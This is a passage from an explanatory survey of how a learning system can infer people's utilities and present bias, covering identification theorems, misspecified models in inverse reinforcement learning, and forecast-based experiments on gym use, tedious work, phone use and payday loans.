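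Their experiments gave better results than the bound would suggest. In three small grid worlds, simulated people chose between a goal of unknown value and a nearer stopping point worth 1, with a 30 percent chance of moving in an unintended direction. The error in the inferred value was small when the learner's model was close to the person's behaviour, and it grew less than proportionally as they diverged. The researchers then had 10 people play a spacecraft-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The learner's estimate of the landing site improved as its model moved from near-perfect play towards the imitated human play. The players' main mistake was failing to allow for gravity, so the human data provide little evidence about present bias.

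Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error as the distance between utility parameters, which can be tiny even when two utility functions rank plans in opposite orders. They also object to the assumption that only one set of utilities fits the data best. Hong and colleagues made both choices knowingly. They argued that nobody can bound how badly a system will perform without knowing where it will use the utilities, because some environments magnify any small error in them.

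None of these results compares naive with sophisticated people. Someone with a lower exponential discount factor is impatient but correctly predicts her own later choices. Skalse and Abate (2024) bring their results together in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* but do not cover hyperbolic discounting. Their paper on non-exponential discounting includes naive and sophisticated planners, but it assumes that the learner has the right model and leaves the case of a wrong discount function to future work.

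### Simulated people with known biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much worse inferences are on average when the learner assumes the wrong model. They used simulated people, because checking an inference about a real person's utilities requires already having a theory of how she reports and acts on them. The simulated people departed from perfect planning in eight ways, including noise, optimism and three forms of short-sightedness, and the researchers varied the strength of each.

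The main test used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible sets of utilities. The learner observed 3, 15 or 30 actions and calculated an exact posterior over those sets. Chan and colleagues scored the posterior by log loss, which is lower when the true utilities get more probability.

When the learner treated a biased person as merely noisy, it often did much worse than with the correct model. In some cases it would have done better to ignore her behaviour and keep its prior. For example, in one grid world, a person who looks only four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see the larger one further off. The learner assumes that she saw both and concludes that they are worth nearly the same.

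A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still beat the noisy model in many cases. A learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, looking a fixed number of steps ahead and having a low discount factor, also did significantly better than one that assumed noise alone. This gives some reason to hope that a learner that assumes the wrong type of present bias would beat one that ignores present bias. The gym example supports that only in part. For the naive member with an e of 24, assuming sophistication gives an estimate of about 31, while assuming no bias gives 0. For the sophisticated person who never joins, assuming naivety gives a limit of 18, which is hardly an improvement on the 17 from assuming no bias.

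A learner that assumes the correct type avoids mistakes, and it can also learn more from biased people than from unbiased ones. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned 3 steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they valued speed, and the learner's log loss was 0.69. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, and the log loss was 1.38, the same as guessing. Similarly, if the learner knows that the woman with the unused gym membership is naive, it can put both a lower and an upper limit on e, whereas a person without present bias who joins and goes reveals only a lower limit.

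Chan and colleagues include hyperbolic discounting, but in a form that cannot represent naivety. Their formula uses one value function for both the person's expectations and her choices, so she always does what she expected. Their simulations therefore don't test how much worse a learner does when it confuses a naive person with a sophisticated one.

Instead of assuming a type, a learner could use data to learn how people plan. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried this by training a neural network to imitate the planning process. The learned planner could lead to better inferences than a wrong assumption, but the loss from replacing exact planning with a trainable approximation was much larger than this gain. The paper recommends combining flexible learning with what researchers already know about human biases.

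### Acting on the wrong type

A wrong model may do no harm if a system only has to predict the same choices in the same setting. The learner that gave membership a utility of 3.9 correctly predicted that 95 percent of the naive population would join. But suppose the gym moves further away, raising the effort of exercising from 16 to 23. The learner still predicts that 95 percent will join, because in its model people value the membership itself, not the exercise. But each naive person now expects exercise to be barely worthwhile, so only 35 percent join.

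The errors become more serious when the system offers help. For example, it could offer a deposit that a member loses if she doesn't exercise. The sophisticated person with an e of 30 would exercise if more than 1 were at stake, so with a deposit of 2 she would join and go, and be better off by 13 in the long run. A system that assumes she is naive would infer that her e is below 18, so it would have little reason to offer her the deposit. It would also predict that she would refuse any commitment that costs something, as naive people do.

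A system that assumes sophistication makes the opposite mistake with a naive person whose e is 24. If the deposit scheme has a fee, she declines it because she is sure she will exercise anyway, and the system infers that she doesn't need help. If the scheme is free, she may sign up, but the system will have set the deposit for someone with an e of about 31, who needs only 0.63 at stake, while she needs more than 4. With a deposit of 1, she stays at home and loses it, so the offer leaves her worse off than no offer.

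### Signs of a wrong type

The first sign of a wrong type is that the learner needs different amounts of noise to explain the same person's choices. If a person's visits to the gym imply an α of 1, her decision to join shouldn't need a much smaller one. Some errors are easy to detect because softmax noise never makes the less valuable of two options the more common choice. At an e of 24, a learner that assumes sophistication gives joining a negative value, so it cannot explain why 95 percent of people join unless it adds something else to its model. But a good fit under one assumption about random payoffs is weak support for the assumed type, because *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* shows that common assumptions of this kind can produce widely varying estimates of time preferences.

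Another sign that the learner has assumed the wrong type is a large estimated utility for something that is normally only a means to an end, such as holding a membership card or staying out of a bar. Some people do enjoy belonging to a gym, but that enjoyment would not depend on how far away the gym is. If the utility is only a product of the wrong model, the estimate will have to change whenever the effort of going changes. A learner can therefore estimate m, the utility of membership, separately for two gyms at different distances and compare the results.

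Estimates of β that differ between tasks also suggest that the learner has assumed the wrong type. If the learner assumes that the naive person in the cinema examples is sophisticated, it infers a β below 0.23 from her report and finds no β that fits her use of the coupon. If it assumes she is naive, any β from 0.38 up to 0.6 explains both. Other mistakes in the model could produce the same disagreement, such as ignoring a person's false beliefs about which films are showing, so the disagreement is evidence of a wrong type only if the learner has reason to think she is well informed.

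The sophisticated person who never joins the gym shows none of these signs. Her refusal fits a naive person with a low e perfectly, without any noise or invented utilities. The learner can discover the error only by testing its predictions in a setting it did not use for fitting. If the effort of exercising falls from 16 to 14, she can trust herself to go, so she joins. A learner that assumes she is naive, and so infers that her e is below 18, gives this a probability of only 11 percent.

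## What choices alone cannot reveal

Suppose a learner assumes the right type and the right kind of noise, and has watched a person for so long that it knows exactly how often she picks each option in each situation. Economists say that data identify a parameter if only one value of it could have produced the data. These data still don't identify the person's utilities together with her β, δ and β̂, unless the learner already knows something about those utilities.

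### Utilities that fit any present bias

In the gym example, exercising lowers utility by 16, and the benefit e comes a period later. Suppose a woman joins half the time when she gets the chance, and exercises half the time as a member. Her δ is 1. Her choices follow softmax with an α of 1, and their noise comes from random shocks to utility, not from error. The learner doesn't know e or the utility of joining, which covers the fee and anything she likes or dislikes about being a member.

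The learner can assume any β and work backwards from observed choices. A member who exercises half the time must on average find exercising and staying at home equally good, so βe must be 16. Dividing 16 by β gives e, which the learner can use to calculate V̂, the long-run value the member expects from membership. Since she joins half the time, the utility of joining must cancel βV̂.

| β | Type | Benefit e | Utility of joining |
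|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No present bias | 16 | −0.7 |
| 0.8 | Sophisticated | 20 | −2.2 |
| 0.8 | Naive | 20 | −3.2 |
| 0.5 | Sophisticated | 32 | −4.3 |
| 0.5 | Naive | 32 | −8.0 |

Every row predicts the same choices, so watching her join and exercise a million more times wouldn't favour one over another.

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, proves that this happens in every problem of this kind with a last date. The proof starts at that date, when the person has no future to consider and her choice frequencies reveal the differences in utility between her options. From these utilities, the learner can calculate what it is worth to an earlier self to arrive at the last date in each state. At the date before, the odds of choosing action a over some reference option 0 satisfy

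ln(P(a | s) / P(0 | s)) = u(s, a) + βδ × (E[V | s, a] − E[V | s, 0])

where the last bracket is the difference in expected future value between the two actions. The learner has just worked out V, so it subtracts that term, and whatever is left must be u(s, a). It then moves back another date. For any β and δ, these steps lead to exactly one set of utilities, and that set fits the choices perfectly.

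Abbring and colleagues prove this for sophisticated people, but the same steps work for anyone else. Once the learner picks a β̂, it can calculate the person's forecast from the utilities it has already found, and use V̂ in place of V.

The utilities are unique only because the proof sets the utility of the reference option to 0 in every state. Abbring and colleagues point out that choice data cannot contradict this convention, although the convention affects what the model predicts about many changes in circumstances.

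### What outside knowledge adds

If the learner knows that the fee of 1 is the only thing about joining that matters to the woman, every row of the table is wrong. Her β must then be 0.958 if she is sophisticated or 0.964 if she is naive. The learner therefore knows β almost exactly but still doesn't know which type she is.

Analysts rarely know an option's utility outright. More often, they know that two situations differ in their future prospects but not in what an option is worth now, which economists call an exclusion restriction. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions* uses margarine as an example. The price of a rival brand doesn't change how much a household enjoys the brand it is buying, but it helps predict future prices, which matter to a household that tends to stay with the brand it bought last.

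If the analyst compares the odds in two such situations, the current utility cancels out and only βδ times a difference in future values remains. For a sophisticated person, those future values depend only on β, δ and observed choice frequencies:

V(s) = −ln P(0 | s) + δ × (β E[V′ | s, 0] + (1 − β) E[V′ | s])

Here V′ is the value at the next date. The first expectation assumes that she takes the reference option, and the second averages over what she actually does. For the gym member with a β of ½ and an e of 32, this gives 8.69, the same as Tsubota's formula.

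Each exclusion restriction therefore gives one polynomial equation in β and δ, with coefficients calculated from the data. With T dates and restrictions at dates t_a and t_b, Bézout's theorem implies that at most (T − t_a)(T − t_b) pairs of β and δ can satisfy both equations. With ten dates and restrictions on the first two, the limit is 72 pairs, though some may not be real or may lie outside the permitted range. Each remaining pair has its own set of utilities.

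If the equations share no solution, the data are inconsistent with the model. If the equations have a common factor, infinitely many pairs of parameter values can fit the data. Abbring and colleagues found no obvious economic meaning for common factors except in special cases, so an analyst has to check for them in each application.

Exclusion restrictions also make the model testable. Without them, no choice data could show the model to be false, as *Identifying the discount factor* (2020) explains for people who are not present-biased.

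### The product and its parts

Estimating β and δ separately requires at least three periods. In the next-to-last period, a person weights the last period by βδ, so her choices then reveal only the product βδ, however many exclusion restrictions the analyst has. In the period before that, she weights the next period by βδ and the last by βδ², and dividing the second weight by the first gives δ.

In practice this is a weak source of information. Abbring and colleagues' equation for that earlier period has three terms, and only one of them contains δ outside the product βδ. That term is also likely to be highly correlated with the others.

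They showed the problem by simulating a million people over three periods, with six states, a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.5. Their method recovered both values from the exact choice probabilities. They then drew 100 samples and estimated β and δ from each. The estimates spread along the curve where βδ is 0.4, which also includes someone with a β of 0.5 and a δ of 0.8, and someone with no present bias and a δ of 0.4. When they fitted a model without present bias to the simulated choices, it gave a δ of 0.40.

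An analyst who ignores present bias may therefore mistake it for extreme impatience. An earlier study of the margarine purchases assumed exponential discounting and estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41, which would mean that households care less than half as much about next week as about this week. Present bias might explain some of this apparent impatience, but the estimate alone can't show how much.

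When periods are days, an analyst can fix δ at 1 and treat the estimated product βδ as β. This is harder to justify when periods are years.

A preference reversal like the one between February and April separates β from δ in these equations. An analyst who sets β to 1 can find the δ that satisfies one equation and then check whether it satisfies the other. If it doesn't, the person's choices are inconsistent with any constant rate of discounting. But each equation involves a long chain of predicted choices, so the reversal is hard to see. Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for evidence that shows reversals more directly, such as people's willingness to restrict their own later choices.

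### Why β̂ needs three dates

β̂ affects a person's choices only through her forecast of what a later self will do, and only when that later self still has a future to discount. A problem therefore needs at least three dates to reveal β̂. She acts on the first (joining a gym, for example), a later self chooses on the second (whether to exercise), and the consequences arrive on the third (the benefit of having exercised).

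Choices on three dates may still reveal little. Suppose the learner knows that joining costs 1 and that e is 32. Members exercise half the time, so β must be ½, and how often people join depends only on β̂. Sophisticated people join 96.6 percent of the time, people with a β̂ of 0.6 join 99.89 percent, and naive people join 99.91 percent. The learner can easily tell whether people are sophisticated, but it would need an enormous sample to distinguish a β̂ of 0.6 from full naivety.

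Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2020), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, studied a population that mixes time-consistent, naive and sophisticated people. They give conditions under which the data determine the share of each type and the exact preferences of the time-consistent and sophisticated people. For naive and partially naive people, they obtain only a range of possible values. Some accounts of the project describe stronger results. An earlier draft, *Time Inconsistency, Expectations and Technology Adoption*, claimed to identify all the time-preference parameters, and Abbring and colleagues credit a 2019 version with exact identification for partially naive people in a three-period model, under a particular set of exclusion restrictions. Naive people's preferences are probably harder to identify because their later choices don't show what they had expected.

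Mahajan and colleagues used the model to explain why people in rural Odisha, India, bought too few insecticide-treated bed nets. They estimated that about two-thirds of their sample were time-inconsistent, and that present bias caused losses of about four times the price of a net.

Fang and Wang had claimed a more general result in their mammogram study, first presented in the 2010 working paper *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*. Proposition 2 of the 2015 published version states that exclusion restrictions "generically" identify the model, including β̂, which would normally mean that identification fails only in exceptional cases. Abbring and Daljord (2019) showed in *A Comment on “Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting”* that the proposition's definition of "generic" is too weak to guarantee this. They gave two examples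 that satisfy the definition, and in one of them the data identify the parameters nowhere. They also found the proof incorrect and incomplete, and concluded that the proposition has no implications for identification.

Fang and Wang's model could still be identified. Abbring and colleagues think it may well be, but their own proof covers only sophisticated people, so it doesn't settle the question for partially naive ones.

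### When people finish a task

*Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, by Heidhues and Strack, shows how little we can learn about present bias from how long people put off unpleasant tasks, though some researchers have treated finishing close to a deadline as a sign of it. In their model, a person has a fixed number of periods in which to do a task once, and may face a penalty if she never does it. Each period she learns her payoff, positive or negative, from doing the task then, and either does it or waits. These payoffs vary at random but always come from the same distribution. The analyst knows the exact probability that she finishes in each period if she hasn't already, but not her payoffs.

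A present-biased person may put off a task because the cost is immediate, while a time-consistent person may put it off because tomorrow could be an easier day. Suppose that δ is 1 and that someone has two days to do a task, with a later penalty of 10 if she doesn't. She does it on the first day with probability 20 percent and, if it is still undone, on the second with probability 50 percent. Either a present-biased or a time-consistent person could behave this way.

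| Person | Cost on the easiest 20% of days | Cost on the next 30% | Cost on the hardest 50% | Waiting on day 1 feels like | Waiting on day 2 feels like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 2 | 8 | 12 | 7.8 | 10 |
| β = ½, naive or sophisticated | 1 | 4 | 12 | 3.2 | 5 |

Both people do the task on the first day only if that day is one of the easiest, and on the second day unless that day is one of the hardest. The present-biased person discounts the future more, but her costs are also lower, so she waits just as often. It doesn't matter here whether she is naive or sophisticated, because either way she correctly predicts which costs she would accept on the second day.

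Heidhues and Strack prove that, whatever a person's β, δ and β̂, her probability of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches. They also prove that, for any sequence of probabilities that never falls and any β and δ, some distribution of payoffs gives a sophisticated person exactly that sequence. The same is true of fully naive people if δ is below 1 and there is a penalty for not finishing. The proofs of this second result don't cover partial naivety.

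The construction for sophisticated people places lumps of probability at the payoffs where each successive self is indifferent between acting and waiting. The analyst can choose the size of each lump to match the observed chance of finishing, then solve for the lumps' locations.

A falling probability of finishing would contradict the model for any one person, but it could arise in a mixed group. If some people always finish immediately and the rest always wait until the last day, the chance of finishing drops to zero after the first day and stays there until the last.

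Knowing the mean and variance of payoffs isn't enough to identify present bias either. If the analyst doesn't know the penalty, any such data could come from a perfectly patient person without present bias, whatever mean and variance the analyst specifies. Any estimate of β below 1 then has to come from further assumptions about the shape of the payoff distribution.

### What the assumed noise does to the estimate

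To show how much the assumed shape of the payoff distribution matters, Heidhues and Strack considered a person with no present bias and a δ of 1 who has five periods to finish a task. Her payoffs are uniformly distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst knows the mean, standard deviation, δ and exact probability of finishing in each period, but assumes a particular shape for the distribution and picks the β that fits best.

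| Assumed distribution | Estimated β if the analyst assumes naivety | Estimated β if the analyst assumes sophistication |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1 | 1 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.57 |

All four wrong shapes for the payoff distribution make a time-consistent person look present-biased. The assumed type barely affects the estimate of β, but the wrong shape can lower it from 1 to 0.56. A wrong model can also fit almost as well as the true one. If the model assumes normal payoffs and a naive person, its average log-likelihood differs from the true model's only in the fifth decimal place, so it would take at least tens of thousands of people to detect the difference. An analyst who compared only the four wrong shapes would choose this model and report a naive person with a β of about 0.82.

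Observing more periods doesn't reliably improve estimates of β. In Heidhues and Strack's *Online Appendix for Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2021), estimates for the same person still range from 0.79 to 0.90 with 60 periods. They also simulated a naive person with a true β of 0.9. With five periods, assuming the wrong payoff distribution gave estimates between 0.47 and 0.73, and the estimates eventually moved further from 0.9 as the number of periods grew. Estimates can also be too high. When the true distribution is logistic and the person is time-consistent (β = 1), assuming extreme value payoffs gives a β of 1.19.

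The logistic row is the closest to softmax, because the difference between two extreme value shocks follows a logistic distribution. A learner using the equivalent of softmax in this example would infer a β of about 0.76 for someone with no present bias. Heidhues and Strack caution that their setup is not a special case of the usual models of dynamic choice. Their person can do the task only once, whereas in the usual models people can take the same action repeatedly, each option has an unbounded shock, and there is often no deadline. They also stress that their results don't rule out identifying present bias with other kinds of data. The errors may therefore differ in size for a learner that observes someone moving around a city or saving for retirement.

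However, in the model that Abbring and colleagues use, where utilities can take any value in any state, such a learner still can't use the choices to test its assumption about the shape of the noise distribution. Assuming a shape can make β identifiable, as Martinez and colleagues proved in 2017 for naive people when δ and the variance of logistic noise are known. But if the assumed shape is wrong, the estimate of β can be wrong too.

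### What waiting is worth to her

The two people in the deadline example finish at the same times, but they would pay different amounts to be free of the task. At the end of the first day, the time-consistent person would pay 7.8 and the present-biased person 3.2. At the end of the second day, they would pay 10 and 5 respectively. An analyst who knows that the penalty is 10 can calculate β from the last figure.

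Heidhues and Strack show what an analyst who doesn't know the penalty can learn from these valuations. If a person waits because payoffs vary a lot, the value of waiting should drop quickly as the deadline approaches, since she has fewer chances left to draw a high payoff. If she waits because she is impatient, it should fall more slowly. For a sophisticated person whose utility is linear in money, they derive inequalities that identify every β and δ consistent with her valuations and finishing times, without assuming a shape for the payoff distribution.

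In Heidhues and Strack's example of a time-consistent person, valuations from five periods narrow β only to between 0.82 and 1.28, even if the analyst correctly sets δ to 1. Valuations from 20 periods determine β quite precisely if δ is fixed at 1, but they can't rule out a β of 0.84 if the analyst doesn't know δ. Heidhues and Strack say that numerical methods could extend the approach to partial naivety, although the analyst would then have another unknown to estimate.

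### Utilities that give the wrong advice

If the learner drops the convention that the reference option is always worth 0, choices may also fail to determine a person's utilities, even when β, δ, β̂ and α are known exactly. For example, suppose a woman has a β of ½, a δ of 1 and a benefit from exercise of 30. Two different sets of utilities fit all her choices.

| | Joining | Exercising | Staying at home as a member | Later benefit of exercise |
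|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utilities | −1 | −16 | 0 | 30 |
| Altered utilities | 49 | −116 | −100 | 30 |

The altered utilities lower both of a member's options by 100, so the comparison between exercising and staying at home is unchanged. Before she joins, that loss is in the future and feels like 50, so the extra 50 for joining cancels it, whether she is naive, sophisticated or in between. But a system meant to serve her long-run interests will set β to 1. Joining and exercising is then worth 13 under the true utilities and −37 under the altered ones, so the system might encourage her to join or warn her against it, depending on which set it happened to learn.

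For people who discount exponentially, researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. Skalse and Abate extend it to naive and sophisticated people. Let Q(s, a) be the value of action a in state s to the self who chooses it. Two utility functions differ by naive potential shaping if

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for every state and action, where Φ can be any function of the state and both Qs are those of a naive person. Sophisticated potential shaping uses the Qs of a sophisticated person instead. Since Φ shifts every option in a state by the same amount, it has no effect on softmax choices. In the table, Φ is 100 for a member and 0 for everyone else.

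Skalse and Abate prove that a utility function with the required Qs exists for every Φ, and the learner can find it by working backwards from the end. They also prove that if two utility functions lead a naive softmax planner to the same choice probabilities, they must differ by naive potential shaping, and the corresponding result holds for sophisticated planners. Even unlimited data therefore leave one number undetermined for each state.

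This ambiguity matters when the learner uses the utilities with a different discount function from the person's. Skalse and Abate prove that if the two functions put different weights on the next period relative to now, then for any utility function there is another that produces the same choices under the person's discounting but different choices under the learner's. This holds in any environment where some action affects the chance of reaching some state, which is nearly every environment. Because βδ is less than δ for anyone who is present-biased, the result covers a system that learns from her choices and then plans for her with β set to 1. If the two functions agree about the next period and differ only later, Skalse and Abate prove the same result only for some environments.

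These theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, and episodes that end within a fixed number of steps. The learner is given exactly how actions change the state, how the person discounts and how noisy her softmax choices are. For sophisticated people, it also assumes that ties are broken evenly. The learner would have less information in practice, so relaxing these assumptions wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

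Restricting the utilities helps here, as it does with a wrong discount factor. Anyone who knows that a gym membership costs about 1 can immediately reject the altered utilities. Skalse and Abate also cite work by Cao and colleagues on reducing the ambiguity by combining observations from several environments, but that work assumes exponential discounting.

### Bias or circumstances

A learner can have the same trouble with biases that have nothing to do with time. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider someone who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success and learns from the results. A biased person misperceives some of those results. For example, if she recognises every success but also mistakes half of all failures for successes, an option that succeeds 20 percent of the time seems to her to succeed 60 percent of the time.

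An observer who sees only her choices can't tell her from an unbiased person whose option really does succeed 60 percent of the time. The two behave identically for as long as the observer watches, so no method that uses only their actions can do better than guessing. The same problem arises in the task with a deadline, except that there the observer can't see the payoffs instead of the success rates.

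Biechy and colleagues show that an observer who can intervene may do better. Suppose a person has confirmation bias, and so dismisses disappointing results more readily the surer she is that an option is good. If the observer makes her favourite option fail many times in a row, she will probably stick with it, whereas an unbiased person will give it up. The test can fail when the misperception doesn't depend on what she believes. For instance, someone who misses some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success would respond to the forced failures as an unbiased person would. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening remains an open question.

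Their theorems don't cover present bias. To test a person's foresight, an observer would need to offer her something whose value today depends on what she expects to do later, because making an option fail doesn't test it.

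## Measuring naivety with forecasts and advance choices

Even a long record of a person's choices can leave her β̂ unknown, so researchers can ask her what she expects to do. If they also ask what she would choose now for a later date, and then observe her choice on that date, they can estimate β, β̂ and her utilities together.

### Three questions about a gym visit

Suppose a woman belongs to a gym and could go next Tuesday. Going takes 16 in effort that day and brings a benefit e of 30 later. Her β is 0.5, her β̂ is 0.8 and her δ is 1. A researcher who doesn't know e, β or β̂ asks her about various fees and bonuses for the visit. She would pay or receive them on Tuesday, and we assume for now that she also feels them that day.

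| Question | When she answers | Her calculation | Highest fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| At what fees would you commit yourself now to going? | A week before | 30 − 16 | 14 |
| At what fees do you expect to go if you can still decide on the day? | A week before | 0.8 × 30 − 16 | 8 |
| At what fees will you go today? | On Tuesday | 0.5 × 30 − 16 | −1, a bonus of 1 |

β drops out when she commits herself, because the effort, the fee and the benefit all lie in the future. Her forecast depends on β̂, and her choice on the day depends on β.

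To recover the parameters, the researcher adds the effort of 16 to each answer, which gives 30, 24 and 15. The first sum is e, and dividing the other two by it gives β̂ = 24/30 = 0.8 and β = 15/30 = 0.5.

This calculation requires the researcher to know that the effort is 16. If he wrongly believes it is 10, he will infer that e is 24, β̂ is 0.75 and β is 0.375. He will still correctly infer the share of her present bias that she foresees. The fee she would commit to exceeds her forecast by 6, which equals (1 − β̂)e, and exceeds the fee she accepts on the day by 15, which equals (1 − β)e. The share is 6/15, or 40 percent, whatever effort he assumes, so he can measure how naive she is without knowing how much she dislikes exercise.

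The date on which she feels the payment matters more. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that people who pay for something usually give up future consumption, whatever day they hand over the money. If so, on Tuesday the woman discounts the fee as well as the benefit. She would still commit to a fee of up to 14, but she would forecast going only if the fee were 10 or less, and on the day she would need a bonus of 2 to go. A researcher who assumed that she felt payments at once would calculate a β̂ of 0.87 and a β of 0.47, and would conclude that she foresees only 25 percent of her bias.

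The method also assumes that δ is 1 over the week, that she learns nothing new about the visit before Tuesday and that she answers honestly. Researchers can encourage her to answer honestly about which fees she would accept by drawing one fee at random and holding her to her answer, as long as both her early and her late answers have some chance of taking effect. Encouraging honest forecasts requires a different incentive, which has its own problems.

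Forecasts are noisy in practice, so a learner would add them to the likelihood, treating each forecast as one more action and predicting it with β̂ instead of β.

### Forecasts of unpleasant work

*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They also predicted how many they would choose when those dates came.

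The pay always arrived after the work. If J is the number of tasks, w the wage and c(J) the unpleasantness of doing them, a present-biased participant chooses J to maximise

wJ − c(J) for work on a later date,

βwJ − c(J) for work today,

and her forecast of a later self's choice maximises β̂wJ − c(J).

She therefore works today as if the wage were only β times as high. Because participants faced several wages, the analyst can see how the number of tasks changes with pay and estimate c along with β and β̂. The analyst does not need to know the cost in advance but has to assume a shape for the cost curve.

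Augenblick and Rabin's participants chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any later date, and the estimated β was 0.83. They mostly failed to foresee this. According to a version of the abstract on Rabin's website, individual estimates implied that participants understood 9 to 18 percent of their present bias.

Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, used a similar design over four weeks in a Harvard laboratory and added forecasts of other people's choices. Participants chose about 3.3 fewer rounds of work when the work was immediate than when they chose in advance. They anticipated almost none of this difference in their own choices, but they expected other participants to choose about 1.4 fewer rounds, roughly 40 percent of the actual difference.

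Fedyk also surveyed 57 accounting students who had to email their instructor the name of a company to analyse. On average, they predicted that they would send the email 22 days before the deadline and that their classmates would send it 9 days before. The actual average was 7 days. The students had no incentive to answer carefully, and we can't tell from the survey whether present bias caused the delay. But the results suggest that a learner might estimate typical behaviour better by asking people about their peers than about themselves.

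### A newer experiment with a different result

Cerrone et al. (2026) question the earlier estimates' assumption that people have the same β and β̂ for money as for effort. Every payment in the earlier experiments came after all the work, so the data could not show whether people treat money and effort differently. Cerrone et al. repeated the work experiment online over three consecutive days and paid everyone on the third, so the money was immediate for choices made that day and delayed for choices made earlier.

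Participants chose 0.52 more jobs (bundles of tasks) for a later day than for the same day, while their forecasts implied a difference of 0.33. The date of payment had almost no effect. In versions of the model that treat money and effort separately, β for effort was between 0.70 and 0.79 and β̂ was between 0.80 and 0.88, so people foresaw about 57 to 67 percent of their bias.

Cerrone et al. replicate the finding that people are present-biased about effort, but their results only weakly contradict the finding that people are almost fully naive. Their analysis includes 80 of the 138 people who started, because they excluded those who dropped out, those who never varied their answers and those who most often gave inconsistent ones. The gap between β and β̂ was not statistically significant, so full sophistication remains possible. Full naivety also remains possible, because the gap between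 β̂ and 1 was not significant in the versions that separate money from effort.

The assumption that Cerrone et al. criticise doesn't explain why the studies disagree. When Cerrone et al. imposed it on their own data, they estimated β at 0.71 and β̂ at 0.74, which would mean participants foresaw about 90 percent of their bias. The assumption therefore made people look more sophisticated, yet Augenblick and Rabin used it and found them naive. Cerrone et al. suggest that it is easier to predict one's choices a day ahead than a week ahead.

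The small effect of the payment date can also be interpreted in two ways. Cerrone et al. take it to mean that people are hardly present-biased about money. In their model, someone with no bias about money would forecast her same-day work correctly even if she were naive about effort, because pay and effort both count in full on the day she works. Cerrone et al. therefore also asked people on the first day to predict how much work they would choose on the second day to do on the third. A person who foresees her bias about effort expects to assign more work to the third day than to the second.

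The other interpretation is that people can spend their earnings whenever they like. Pay is then always a future reward, and a worker weighs today's effort against β times the wage, as in Augenblick and Rabin's model, so forecasts of same-day work do reveal β̂. Payment dates alone can't show which interpretation is right, because the dates should make no difference under either one.

### Phones

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested people's forecasts of their everyday phone use. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants completed four surveys three weeks apart and predicted their future use.

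People in the control group underestimated their use in the next period by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 percent. They made this error in every survey, although their use was fairly steady and the researchers had reminded them of their recent use before they answered.

Whether an error of 4 percent is large depends on how much people would have liked to cut down. The researchers let some participants set daily limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so the limits work like choices made in advance. This group used the apps 22 minutes less per day. If the limits removed the whole self-control problem, as the main estimates assume, people foresaw about 16 of those 22 minutes, or roughly 70 percent. If the limits removed only part of it, the share they foresaw would be higher. The comparison is rough because the forecasts and the limits come from different groups.

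The participants had responded to advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, so the estimates may not apply to people in general. A Brookings (2026) brief on social media addiction is based on the same experiment, so it is not an independent replication.

### Payday loans

A person's willingness to pay for an incentive can also reveal how she expects to behave. Suppose the effort of going to the gym varies from day to day, and the woman with an e of 30 and a β̂ of 0.8 predicts that a bonus of 2 would raise her chance of going from 50 to 60 percent. If she were time-consistent, the bonus would be worth about 1.1 to her, which is 2 times her average chance of 55 percent. The extra visits would add little value because she was nearly indifferent about them.

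Since she expects to be present-biased, she thinks her later self would find the extra visits barely worthwhile. Seen from today, however, each is worth (1 − β̂)e, or 6. The bonus is worth another 0.6 to her because it gets her to go, so she values it at about 1.7. A researcher who knows her forecasts can divide the extra 0.6 by the 10 percentage points of extra visits to recover the 6. The 6 is also the difference between the fee she would commit to and the fee at which she forecasts going.

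Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, used this approach with customers of a large payday lender in Indiana, adapting it from a study of exercise by Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), *Who Chooses Commitment?*. In 41 shops, 1,205 borrowers gave valid answers about how likely they were to take out another payday loan within eight weeks. They then chose between various certain payments and a $100 reward they would receive only if they stayed out of payday debt for those eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned some borrowers the conditional reward and others no reward, then checked everyone's later borrowing in a statewide database.

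On average, borrowers predicted a 70 percent chance of borrowing again, and 74 percent of the group without a reward did so. Suppose a borrower expects the reward to lower her chance from 70 to 50 percent. Her chance of not borrowing is then 30 percent without the reward and 50 percent with it, which averages to 40 percent. If she is time-consistent and doesn't mind risk, the $100 reward is therefore worth about $40 to her. Borrowers valued the reward about 30 percent more than this kind of calculation implies. A separate choice involving a lottery showed that they disliked risk, which should have lowered their valuations, so the 30 percent premium probably understates how much they wanted help.

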